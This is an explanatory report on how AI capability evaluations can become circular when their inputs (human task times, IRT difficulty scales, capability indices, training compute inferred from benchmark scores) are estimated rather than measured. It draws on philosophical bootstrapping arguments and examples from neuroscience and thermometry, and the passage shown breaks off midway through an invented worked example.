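# Circularity in AI capability evaluations whose inputs are estimated rather than measured

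## The inputs of a capability evaluation and why they are estimated

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers use such tests to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards, and forecasters use them to judge how fast AI is advancing. Evaluators mark the system's answers right or wrong, but the conclusions people draw from the test usually depend on other numbers too, such as how hard the questions were or how much computing power went into the system. Evaluators often can't measure these numbers, so they estimate them, sometimes from the scores of AI systems. This can make the evaluation circular, because an assumption about AI capability used in the estimate can reappear in the result and be mistaken for evidence.

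The claim that an AI system "can do two-hour tasks" refers to tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, so making it requires knowing how long tasks take people. The best-known figures come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This record contains only successes and failures. The hours come mostly from timing people whom METR paid to do the same tasks. They were professionals with about five years of experience on average and little or no prior knowledge of the project.

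The "two hours" figure for GPT-5 depends as much on whose working times were used as on GPT-5 itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on a handful of real issues. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held across the whole task suite, GPT-5's 137 minutes of contractor time would be between 8 and 27 minutes of maintainer time, even though its answers would be the same. The ratio is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which are designed to need little context.

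### Answers plus inputs

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that evaluations are inferences, even though people present them as simple measurements, and that this is true even of a plain percentage of correct answers. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. If an AI system is sensitive to how a question is worded, and the benchmark has only one wording per question, the error doesn't average out. Jo and Wilson gave seven small open-source AI systems reworded versions of eight tasks and found a systematic gap between the original score and the average over rewordings in 38 of 56 comparisons, reaching 15 percentage points in the worst cases. So even a reported score of 70% depends on an assumption about wording, and claims about time, cost or speed of progress depend on many more assumptions.

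In this report, an input is any quantity an evaluation needs besides the AI system's answers. The most familiar input is task difficulty, which can be expressed as the time a human takes to complete the task.

Resources are another input. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train an AI system, and an evaluator needs it to judge whether the system is better than others trained with the same amount. Raw compute is a poor guide over several years because training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, estimates that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms, so that equal values mean equal capability. By Epoch AI's estimate, a training run of $10^{25}$ operations with this year's methods has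 the same effective compute as a run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ with last year's. Epoch AI did not measure the factor of six directly, but derived it by comparing a trend in estimated capability with data on training compute.

Human labour is a resource too, and AI systems now change how much a given amount of it produces. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. If a team finishes in one month what would have taken it three months without AI, the uplift is 3. The three-month figure is hard to establish because the team did the work only once, with AI.

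Grades are also an input. METR's tasks come with scoring programs, but some of these return a continuous score, so someone has to choose the threshold for success. For a set of eight-hour research engineering problems, METR set the threshold at the average score of people who had worked on them for seven to nine hours. Open-ended work has no scoring program. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade answers to GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks. Answer keys can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI rescales the scores to compensate.

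Finally, a result counts as fast or surprising only against a trend. Kwa and colleagues reported that the length of task that leading AI systems could do had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. That trend is fitted to estimates, and it changes when the tasks change. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, on a mostly overlapping set of AI systems. An AI system ahead of the old trend could therefore be exactly on the new one.

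### AI systems and estimators

The word "model" can mean either the AI system being tested or the statistical fit that turns the test results into a number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the word only for the statistics and calls language models "AIs". It is simpler to avoid using "model" on its own. Here, "AI system" means the system whose capability is being evaluated, and "estimator" means whatever supplies an input that nobody measured.

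Most estimators are curves that an analyst fits to the cases with known values and uses to estimate the missing ones. An estimator can also be an AI system. Liu and colleagues, for instance, gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 task descriptions and asked how many minutes an expert would need for each task. The remaining kind is a forecasting model, a set of equations about AI progress whose parameters its authors chose, such as the uplift they expect from future systems.

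Human experts also estimate missing inputs, and METR relies on them for task lengths where it has no usable timings. Their estimates can be badly wrong, but an expert can estimate a task's length without having seen how AI systems did on it. An estimate from a curve fitted to AI scores depends on those scores.

### Fitting a time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To compute it, METR gives every task a length $t$. Where people have done the task under timed conditions, $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

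$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$ are the ones that make each AI system's observed results most likely. Each task gets less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the curve passes through 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

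The odds of success on a task of length $t$ are $(h/t)^\beta$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. With a two-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$, the odds are two to one (67%) on a one-hour task and one to two (33%) on a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are four to one, which here is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. This slope is realistic but slightly steep, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

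The human times enter this formula only through the ratio $h/t$. Doubling every $t$ therefore doubles the fitted $h$ and leaves $\beta$ and the quality of the fit unchanged. The AI system's results can't show whether the human times are all wrong by the same factor, because the scale of $h$ comes entirely from those times.

The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate. METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing those failures lowered the estimate even though performance had improved. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, which is the more sensible result. The choice of curve shape makes a real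 difference for an AI system near the top of the suite, where few tasks are hard enough to constrain the fit.

METR's formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that all the AI systems share and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. Their estimates did better than a METR-style baseline on all twelve of their measures of predictive accuracy, which they computed on task families they had kept out of the fit. This suggests that the conversion from human time to difficulty should itself be estimated.

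### Item response theory and its missing units

METR gets its difficulties from people. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, gets them from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the AI system and $b$ is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The parameter $a$ is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success changes as ability passes difficulty. A task with $a = 0$ gives no information about ability, because every AI system has the same chance of success on it.

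The fit estimates $a$, $b$ and $\theta$ together from a table of which AI system solved which task. A task that only the strongest systems solve gets a high $b$, and a system that solves tasks with high $b$ gets a high $\theta$. This is convenient because no one has to time people on the tasks.

The price is that the numbers have no units. Suppose $\theta = 2$, $b = 1$ and $a = 1$. The chance of success is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Now multiply every ability and difficulty by 10, add 100, and divide every $a$ by 10. The ability becomes 120, the difficulty 110 and the discrimination 0.1, and the chance of success is still $\sigma(0.1 \times 10) = \sigma(1)$. In general,

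$$\frac{a}{k}\big[(k\theta + c) - (kb + c)\big] = a(\theta - b)$$

for any positive $k$ and any $c$. Every version of the scale fits the table equally well, so more data of the same kind will never show which is right. An analyst who wants hours has to bring them in from outside.

An anchor is the set of measured cases that gives an estimator's scale its units. Liu and colleagues anchor an IRT scale with tasks that have recorded human times. They fit a straight line, $\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$, where $b$ is a task's difficulty on the IRT scale. The slope and intercept fix the scale's unit and zero point, which the IRT fit leaves open. Human time is only one possible anchor. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading ability, as an older example of anchoring.

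### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index is one score per AI system, fitted from many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the IRT curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ the benchmark's slope. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate the slope. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a system's expected score rises from 39% to 59% as its ECI goes from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%.

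Epoch AI fits all three quantities at once, using only the benchmark scores of 264 AI systems on 59 benchmarks, with at least four scores per system. Epoch AI makes no assumption in the fit about how capability relates to release date, developer or training compute, which is an important strength. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose roughly linearly over time. Release dates weren't used in the fit, so they can't have introduced that pattern.

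The fit assumes that a single number can describe an AI system. Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Anthropic's Claude systems scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on a multimodal one. They also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI systems do well on them yet and scores near zero provide little information about where the 50% point lies.

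The ECI faces the same problem of units. Ho and colleagues dealt with it by fixing the slope of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1 and its difficulty at 0. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so their scores have no uncertainty by construction. Unlike Liu and colleagues' anchor, neither choice ties the scale to anything outside it. Absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but differences between AI systems are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR's time horizons are now among the index's 59 benchmarks, so the two measures are no longer separate, if they ever were. Because all the results go into one fit, an AI system's score can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other systems.

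### Why the measurements are missing

Timing experts takes many hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and still relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks. On the two suites with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. The resulting measurements are also rough. METR puts 80% of single timed attempts within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, compared with a factor of 4 for its estimates. A single timed attempt is therefore not much more accurate than an estimate, and most of the advantage of timing comes from averaging several people's times.

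Developers know how much training compute they used, but they often don't disclose it for their leading systems, so outsiders have to infer it, sometimes from the system's own benchmark scores. Effective compute would be an estimate even with full disclosure, because adjusting for better algorithms requires judging that two systems are equally capable. An analyst who says that something sped up progress also has to estimate the comparison trend, which is the progress that would have happened without it.

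The gap is widening for human times, because AI systems are now attempting tasks that are too long to time in large numbers. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its current suite. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the method can easily go past 30 hours, and the amount of human work required supports their doubt. A one-month task is about 167 working hours, and METR typically collects around four attempts per task, so timing just one such task would take up to 668 hours. That is over a quarter of all the human work behind the 2025 paper, and some of the people would probably fail.

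## What makes an evaluation circular

An evaluation becomes circular when someone uses its result to support the assumption that produced one of its estimated inputs. Estimating a missing input is not circular by itself. An evaluator who can't pay for 668 hours of expert work on one task has to estimate the task's length, and the estimate may be a good one.

Suppose an analyst computes an input using an assumption A, combines it with an AI system's answers, and gets a result R. She can report that R holds if A is true. But R is evidence for A only if R would probably have been different had A been false. A self-confirming loop is an evaluation whose result would be much the same whether or not the assumption behind its estimated input were true.

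### The ratio test

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the support as a number:

$$\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(\text{not-}A\mid R)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not-}A)}\times\frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(R\mid \text{not-}A)}$$

The left side is the odds on A after seeing the result, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is the support that R gives to A. If it equals 1, the odds don't change.

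Suppose a reader thinks A is 50% likely. With a properly measured input, an evaluation's result might have a probability of 0.95 if A is true and 0.10 if A is false. The result is then 9.5 times as likely if A is true, so seeing it should raise the reader's confidence in A to about 90%. Now suppose the evaluator computes the input by assuming A instead of measuring it, and this raises the probability of the same result when A is false to 0.90. The result is then only 1.06 times as likely if A is true, and the reader's confidence should rise to only about 51%.

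The circular and non-circular evaluations can report exactly the same result, and in both cases that result has a probability of 0.95 if A is true. They differ in the probability of getting the result if A is false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Circularity raises that probability, so the result is weaker evidence for A.

Circularity is therefore a matter of degree. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.50, the reader would move from 50% to about 66%, so the result would still be evidence, but much weaker than it looked. Finding a loop also gives no reason to think A is false, since the reader who ends up at 51% has learned almost nothing about A.

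An evaluation can also be circular about one claim and informative about another. AI systems' successes and failures on METR's tasks are just as likely if METR's human times are all too long by the same factor as if the times are accurate, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is exactly 1. The same results are still good evidence that one AI system is more capable than another, because such an error would not change the ranking.

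### Three ways a loop arises

In the simplest case, the result follows from the input by algebra. Someone assumes that a car travels at 60 km/h, times a journey at two hours, and calculates the distance as 120 km. If he then divides 120 km by two hours, he will get 60 km/h whatever the car's actual speed was. A reader can spot this from the formulas alone. The same thing happens in AI when someone estimates a system's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores and then observes that the scores fit that estimate.

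Jo and Wilson prove a related result about the wording of benchmark questions. When the wordings in a benchmark are not an independent sample of all the natural ones, an evaluator can add any constant to the estimate of an AI system's true accuracy, and subtract it from the estimated effect of wording, without changing the predicted scores. For example, a score of 70% is just as probable if true accuracy is 60% and wording adds ten points as it is if true accuracy is 70% and wording has no effect. An evaluator who assumes that wording has no effect will conclude that true accuracy is 70%, but that conclusion is not evidence for the assumption. Jo and Wilson avoid this problem by generating new wordings, which give them a different kind of data.

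More often the input and the result share data or errors, which biases the result towards A without guaranteeing it. Suppose an instrument measures two unrelated quantities and makes the same error in both when measuring the same object. If the shared error accounts for half the variance in each set of measurements, the two sets will have a correlation of 0.5. Analysts run this risk when they estimate how long a task takes people based on which AI systems solved it, and then use those estimates to measure AI systems. The formulas alone won't reveal the problem, so a reader has to trace where each number came from.

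An evaluation can also be circular because the same people choose the parameters and judge whether the outcome fits, with some discretion in both, even if the two steps share no formula or dataset. Suppose there are ten reasonable ways to grade an outcome, and each has a 20% chance of making A look right when A is false. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one made A look right would be $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. A judge who settles on a method that makes A look right therefore raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio from 0.20 to 0.89. The judge may do this in good faith, by trying another method whenever a result looks odd. Forecasters face this problem when they grade their forecasts of AI progress with their own estimates of uplift. Readers need a record of what the judges committed to before they saw the outcome.

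### Faults that resemble a loop

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI system's training data includes the test questions. It makes the system's answers overstate its ability, and measuring every input perfectly would not fix this. An evaluation can be circular even without contamination.

Overfitting is related to circularity but distinct from it. An estimator overfits when it fits the random noise in its data and so predicts new cases badly. This makes an evaluation circular only if someone reports the good fit to the old data as evidence for the estimator. An evaluation can also be circular when the estimator predicts new cases well, if those cases depend on the same assumption as the old ones.

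Ordinary bias pushes a number in one direction. For example, an evaluator who wants maintainers' working times but uses those of slower contractors will get horizons that are too long. This error is serious but not circular, because nobody computed the contractors' times from an assumption and then cited the horizon as proof of that assumption. Someone could find the error by timing maintainers, which Kwa and colleagues did.

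Calibration is often harmless. For example, Epoch AI fixes the scores of two AI systems to set the scale of its index. It would be algebraically circular to then report the gap between those two scores as a finding, but Epoch AI does not do this, and the choice of scores does not affect the ranking of AI systems.

### The petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel published a simple version of the problem in 2000, and philosophers have argued about it since. A driver called Roxanne has a petrol gauge that works, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. As Briesen describes her reasoning in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, she sees that the gauge reads full, believes because of the gauge that the tank is full, and deduces that the gauge matched the tank on this occasion. After doing this many times, she has a perfect record of matches and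 concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Each of Roxanne's steps looks acceptable and her conclusion is true, yet almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about her gauge. The ratio test supports this judgment. Roxanne can compare the gauge only with its own readings, so her method would produce a perfect record whether or not the gauge worked. The ratio is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 even if she repeats the exercise for a year.

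A dipstick would change this. Suppose a working gauge agrees with the dipstick on 95% of days, while a broken one shows one of five levels at random and agrees on 20%. One agreement is then 4.75 times as likely if the gauge works as if it is broken. For three agreements the ratio is about 107, enough to raise Roxanne's confidence that the gauge works from 50% to 99%. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* points out that philosophers call the dipstick an "independent" check without explaining what independence requires. The ratio suggests at least a working answer, which is that a check is independent to the extent that a broken gauge would probably fail it.

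Titelbaum's own diagnosis is that Roxanne is carrying out a "no-lose investigation". It has three conditions:

- At the start, she has no justification for believing the claim.
- She knows in advance that the investigation will not leave her with justification for denying it.
- She knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

Titelbaum argues that, apart from some odd cases involving memory loss, no correct theory of justification should allow this, because an investigation that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. Probability theory contains the same idea. Before an investigation, a person's probability for A must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

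$$P(A)=\sum_R P(R)\,P(A\mid R)$$

If no possible outcome would lower her probability, none can raise it, or the average would come out too high.

In Titelbaum's version, Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds some petrol each day before she looks, so the readings form no pattern. Without him, she could notice that the needle sinks as she drives and jumps when she fills up. A stuck gauge wouldn't do that, so she would have some evidence that the gauge works without opening the tank.

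Jonathan Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in General*, located the fault in the inductive step and proposed a principle, "No Feedback", to rule it out. Suppose someone draws intermediate conclusions from some data and uses them to argue for a final conclusion. Under No Feedback, the argument fails if it needs the intermediate conclusions to make the final one more probable than the original data made it. Roxanne's data are the gauge readings, her intermediate conclusions are the fuel levels, and her final conclusion is that the gauge is reliable. A list of readings such as "full, a quarter, a half" is no evidence that the gauge is reliable, and the fuel levels can't add any because she inferred them from that list.

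The No Feedback principle gives a practical test for evaluations. The data are the AI system's answers and whatever the evaluator measured, and the estimated inputs are intermediate conclusions. A reader can set the estimates aside and ask whether the data alone support conclusion A. If they don't, adding the estimates back won't help.

Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that Weisberg's blanket rejection goes too far and that more modest restrictions would be enough. A graded test partly accommodates their view, because it can count a partly circular argument as weak evidence where a flat prohibition would reject it.

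Barnett (2013) offers a different diagnosis in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, arguing that there is nothing especially wrong with asking an unverified source about its own reliability. The mistake is to trust an unverified source about anything, so Roxanne has already gone wrong when she believes that the tank is full. Applied to evaluations, this would mean that an unchecked estimator is no better a guide to an AI system's capability than to its own accuracy. This seems right for an estimator that nobody has checked at all. But most estimators in AI evaluation have had some checking, and for those it still matters which conclusions go beyond what the checks covered.

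Barnett also gives an example of how much depends on what "A is false" includes. A visitor to an island wants to know whether someone is a knight, who answers every question correctly, a knave, who answers every question incorrectly, or a fool, who answers at random. He asks, "Are you a knight?" A knight answers yes, and so does a knave, since the correct answer would be no. A fool answers yes half the time. If the three were equally likely to begin with, a yes raises the probability of a knight from 33% to 40%. The increase comes entirely from the fool becoming less likely, because the answer does nothing to distinguish a knight from a knave. An evaluation can fail in the same way, by giving evidence that an estimator is not just producing noise but no evidence that it is free of a consistent error.

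### Selecting and testing on the same noise

A dispute in neuroscience produced a clear demonstration of how reusing data can make an analysis circular. A brain scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers often pick the voxels that respond differently to two tasks and then analyse only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) use the term double dipping for using the same scans in both steps. To test its effect, they replaced the brain data with random numbers. A program that tried to tell from the selected voxels which task a person was doing still appeared to succeed more often than chance. When they selected the voxels using only the part of the data that trained the program, its accuracy on the remaining part fell to chance.

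The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simpler setting. If 1,000 voxels contain only noise, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the 5% with the highest values will average about 2.06. In a second scan, the same 50 voxels will average about zero, because their high values in the first scan were due to chance.

A brain-imaging analysis is circular when its input is a list of voxels assumed to respond to a task and its result is that they do. Running the whole analysis on random numbers directly measures how often it produces that result when the assumption is false. Unfortunately, few evaluations of any kind include such a run. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers they surveyed from five leading journals in 2008.

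Unlike the car's 60 km/h, the result here is not certain in advance. If the voxels respond strongly to the task, selection adds only a little to a large true effect, and a second scan will reproduce most of the measured effect. When the same data are used for selection and measurement, the distortion depends on how noisy the data are and how strictly the analyst selected, so reuse alone does not show how bad the problem is.

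### Can calibration data also confirm?

Some people would draw a stricter rule from double dipping: data used to build a theory can never support it. A great deal of science would fail this requirement, which philosophers call use-novelty. For example, climate modellers adjust uncertain quantities, such as the cooling effect of aerosols, until their simulations match the temperature record, and critics complain that the modellers then count the match as a success.

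Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this double-counting can be legitimate. They distinguish the structure of a climate simulation from the versions of it produced by setting its free parameters. Ordinary use of Bayes' theorem can show that the record favours some parameter values over others, which is calibration. Applied to the same record, the theorem can also show that one structure is favoured over a rival, if the first would have made the record more probable, averaging over all the parameter values that were plausible beforehand.

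The same data can both set a hypothesis's free parameter and support the hypothesis. Suppose three instruments each return a whole number from 0 to 9. Under hypothesis A, all three always show the same number, but which of the ten it is remains open. Under the rival hypothesis, each shows a random number. The readings are 7, 7 and 7. The probability of this is 1 in 10 under A, because the common number could have been any of the ten, and 1 in 1,000 under the rival. The readings therefore set A's free parameter to 7 and also support A over the rival by a ratio of 100.

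The averaging is needed because an analyst who sets the common number to 7 after seeing the readings gives them a probability of 1 and gets a ratio of 1,000. That ratio is ten times too high because the analyst didn't predict the 7. A theory with three free parameters, one for each instrument, can match any readings, so matching 7, 7 and 7 gives it no advantage over the random hypothesis.

This objection succeeds against a ban on reusing data, and the definition of a self-confirming loop should not include one. It should depend on whether the assumption could have failed to fit. Ho and colleagues used the same benchmark scores to fit their index and to look for problems with it, and they found some in the uneven results of the Claude systems. Their index assumes that one number can describe an AI system, but that assumption could still have failed to fit the scores. Steele and Werndl's argument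 does not help the man with the car, because his 60 km/h could not have failed to fit.

### Regnault's thermometers

A more sweeping objection is that every measurement rests on theory, so the charge of circularity applies to everything or to nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the philosopher William Alston's version. The simplest way to show that sense perception is reliable is to count how many of a sample of perceptual beliefs are true. But checking them requires looking, listening and touching, so the argument relies on perception to show that perception is reliable. Alston thought the same problem applied to our other basic sources of belief.

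Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a circularity problem in the history of thermometers. A mercury thermometer measures temperature correctly only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check that, one would have to plot mercury's volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be correct. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers all agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers had marked those points on them, but they disagreed in between, and nobody could say which was right.

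In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault worked around that problem by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability. He made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass, set them to match at the fixed points and heated them together. At high temperatures their readings differed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, even when he varied the density of the air inside them. Regnault concluded that mercury thermometers were unsuitable as a standard for precise work, and he used air thermometers instead.

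Regnault's test needed very little theory. He had to assume that a well-stirred bath has one temperature at a time, so that two instruments giving different readings in it can't both be right, but he didn't have to assume that mercury or air expands evenly. Unlike Roxanne's test, his could count against an instrument, as it did with mercury.

Agreement among air thermometers was weaker evidence for the air scale than disagreement would have been against it. If air itself expands unevenly, the thermometers could agree perfectly and all be wrong by the same amount at 250 degrees. Their agreement ruled out errors that vary with the density of the air, but not errors common to all air thermometers. Confidence in the air scale needed other support, which came later when William Thomson defined temperature through the theory of heat engines and experiments with James Joule showed that air thermometers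 came close to the scale he had defined.

Evaluators can't avoid assumptions, but that doesn't make all evaluations equally circular. Regnault and Roxanne both relied on the instruments they were checking, but Regnault designed his checks so that they would reveal a faulty instrument.

### Are all benchmarks circular?

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, claims that circularity is a general feature of AI benchmarks. He argues that every benchmark builds in a theory of the capability it is supposed to measure. Developers improve their systems against the benchmark, people come to treat a good score as having the capability, and the meaning of the capability shrinks to whatever the benchmark can detect. He distinguishes this from contamination and from Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, people chase a measure until it drifts away from a fixed target, whereas in his account the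 meaning of the capability changes.

This process takes years and affects the meaning of words such as "reasoning", whereas a self-confirming loop affects a number inside one evaluation. A benchmark could have either problem without the other.

The test that Kalaitzidis proposes is nevertheless related to the ratio test. A benchmark fails it if a system without the relevant mechanism can pass the benchmark, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has the mechanism. This standard is so demanding that a medical test that gives a false positive for one healthy person in a hundred would fail it, though a positive result from such a test can be strong evidence of disease. The strength of the evidence depends on how often systems without the mechanism pass, which Kalaitzidis doesn't estimate.

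Kalaitzidis's evidence is a single worked audit, with no data. It covers a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously, and two tests they suggest: how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match people on these measures by brute-force optimisation, without learning in the way the proposal describes. That is possible, but a limit on hours of exposure makes brute force much harder, since today's language models learn from far more words than any child hears. The tests are also still proposals, so the audit shows at most that they would measure the wrong thing. It can't show the feedback that the paper is named after, because that would require watching a definition change as developers worked towards a benchmark.

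Kalaitzidis says his method should be abandoned if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions as well as the criteria derived from it. That is a fair test, but nobody appears to have run it. He is less careful about reproducibility. He says independent researchers who apply the method should reach similar requirements, but if they disagree, he counts the disagreement as "a finding rather than a defect". This brings his own investigation close to a no-lose one, because neither agreement nor disagreement would count against the method.

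A benchmark score can't be used to test the benchmark's own definition of a capability. If an AI system fails half the problems in a coding benchmark, the failures are evidence about the system, because a better programmer would have passed more of them. But neither the passes nor the failures can show that the problems are a good measure of coding ability, so citing a high score as proof that they are is circular. Most people who report benchmark scores use them to compare AI systems, which isn't circular because either system could score higher.

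## Training compute inferred from benchmark scores

If an analyst infers an AI system's training compute from its benchmark scores, comparing the two is circular because the formula used for the inference determines how they relate. Epoch AI infers compute this way in its public database when developers disclose too little for any other method, and it tells users not to compare those figures with benchmark scores. The advice also matters outside the database, because compute figures are used in other calculations, including estimates of how fast AI algorithms are improving.

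### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two other methods, neither of which needs benchmark scores. With one, if a developer has published a language model's size and the amount of text it trained on, an analyst can estimate the number of operations as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

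If the developer has described only the hardware, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed. Training ImageGPT, an OpenAI system from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that the chips ran at 30% of that peak, which gives $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The 30% is a guess, but large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, so the resulting error is probably less than a factor of two.

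When these details are also scarce, Epoch AI turns to scores:

1. Collect many AI systems whose training compute and benchmark scores are both known.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that gives the score as a function of compute.
3. Find the undisclosed system's score on each curve and read off the compute that corresponds to it.
4. Hold out some of the scores and check that the estimates are still reasonable.
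5. Combine the result with any other information about the computing resources the developer had.

The choice of a sigmoid comes from David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which covered 36 systems of different sizes from 11 families. Owen fitted curves to the systems with less compute and used them to predict the scores of those with more. Across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions for whole benchmarks were off by 6 percentage points on average, and scores on individual tasks were much less predictable.

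Owen predicted scores from compute. Epoch AI does the reverse, estimating compute from scores, which magnifies errors wherever the curve of score against compute is nearly flat. On a sigmoid, a one-percentage-point error in a score of 95% shifts the logarithm of the estimated compute about five times as much as the same error at 50%. Using many benchmarks helps, because a system near the top of one curve may be in the middle of another.

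Using the curve to infer compute from a score also assumes that the undisclosed system's algorithms are about as efficient as those of the systems used to fit the curve. Epoch AI tries to make this assumption more realistic by fitting the curve only to similar systems, which for leading language models from 2024 meant those at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This is sensible, but nobody can calculate the undisclosed system's efficiency without knowing its compute, so the analyst still has to assume that it belongs in that group.

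Epoch AI labels the figures in its database "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. For a speculative estimate of $10^{26}$ operations, that range is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{27}$. The labels describe how large the error is likely to be, not whether the estimate is circular. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, but it does not come from GPT-4's scores. A figure derived from scores could be more accurate and still be useless for studying how scores depend on compute.

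Removing the speculative figures would not eliminate the circularity. Epoch AI's rule is to exclude every score-based compute estimate from analyses of benchmarks against compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter out these estimates.

### A system that can't miss the line

An invented example shows why the rule is needed. Suppose systems with known compute follow a straight line,

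$$\text{score} = 40 + 12\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{F}{10^{25}}\right)$$

where $F$ is training compute in operations. A new system scores 64, and its developer discloses nothing. The score is 24 points above 40, and each 12 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute, so the analyst assigns the system $10^{27}$ operations.

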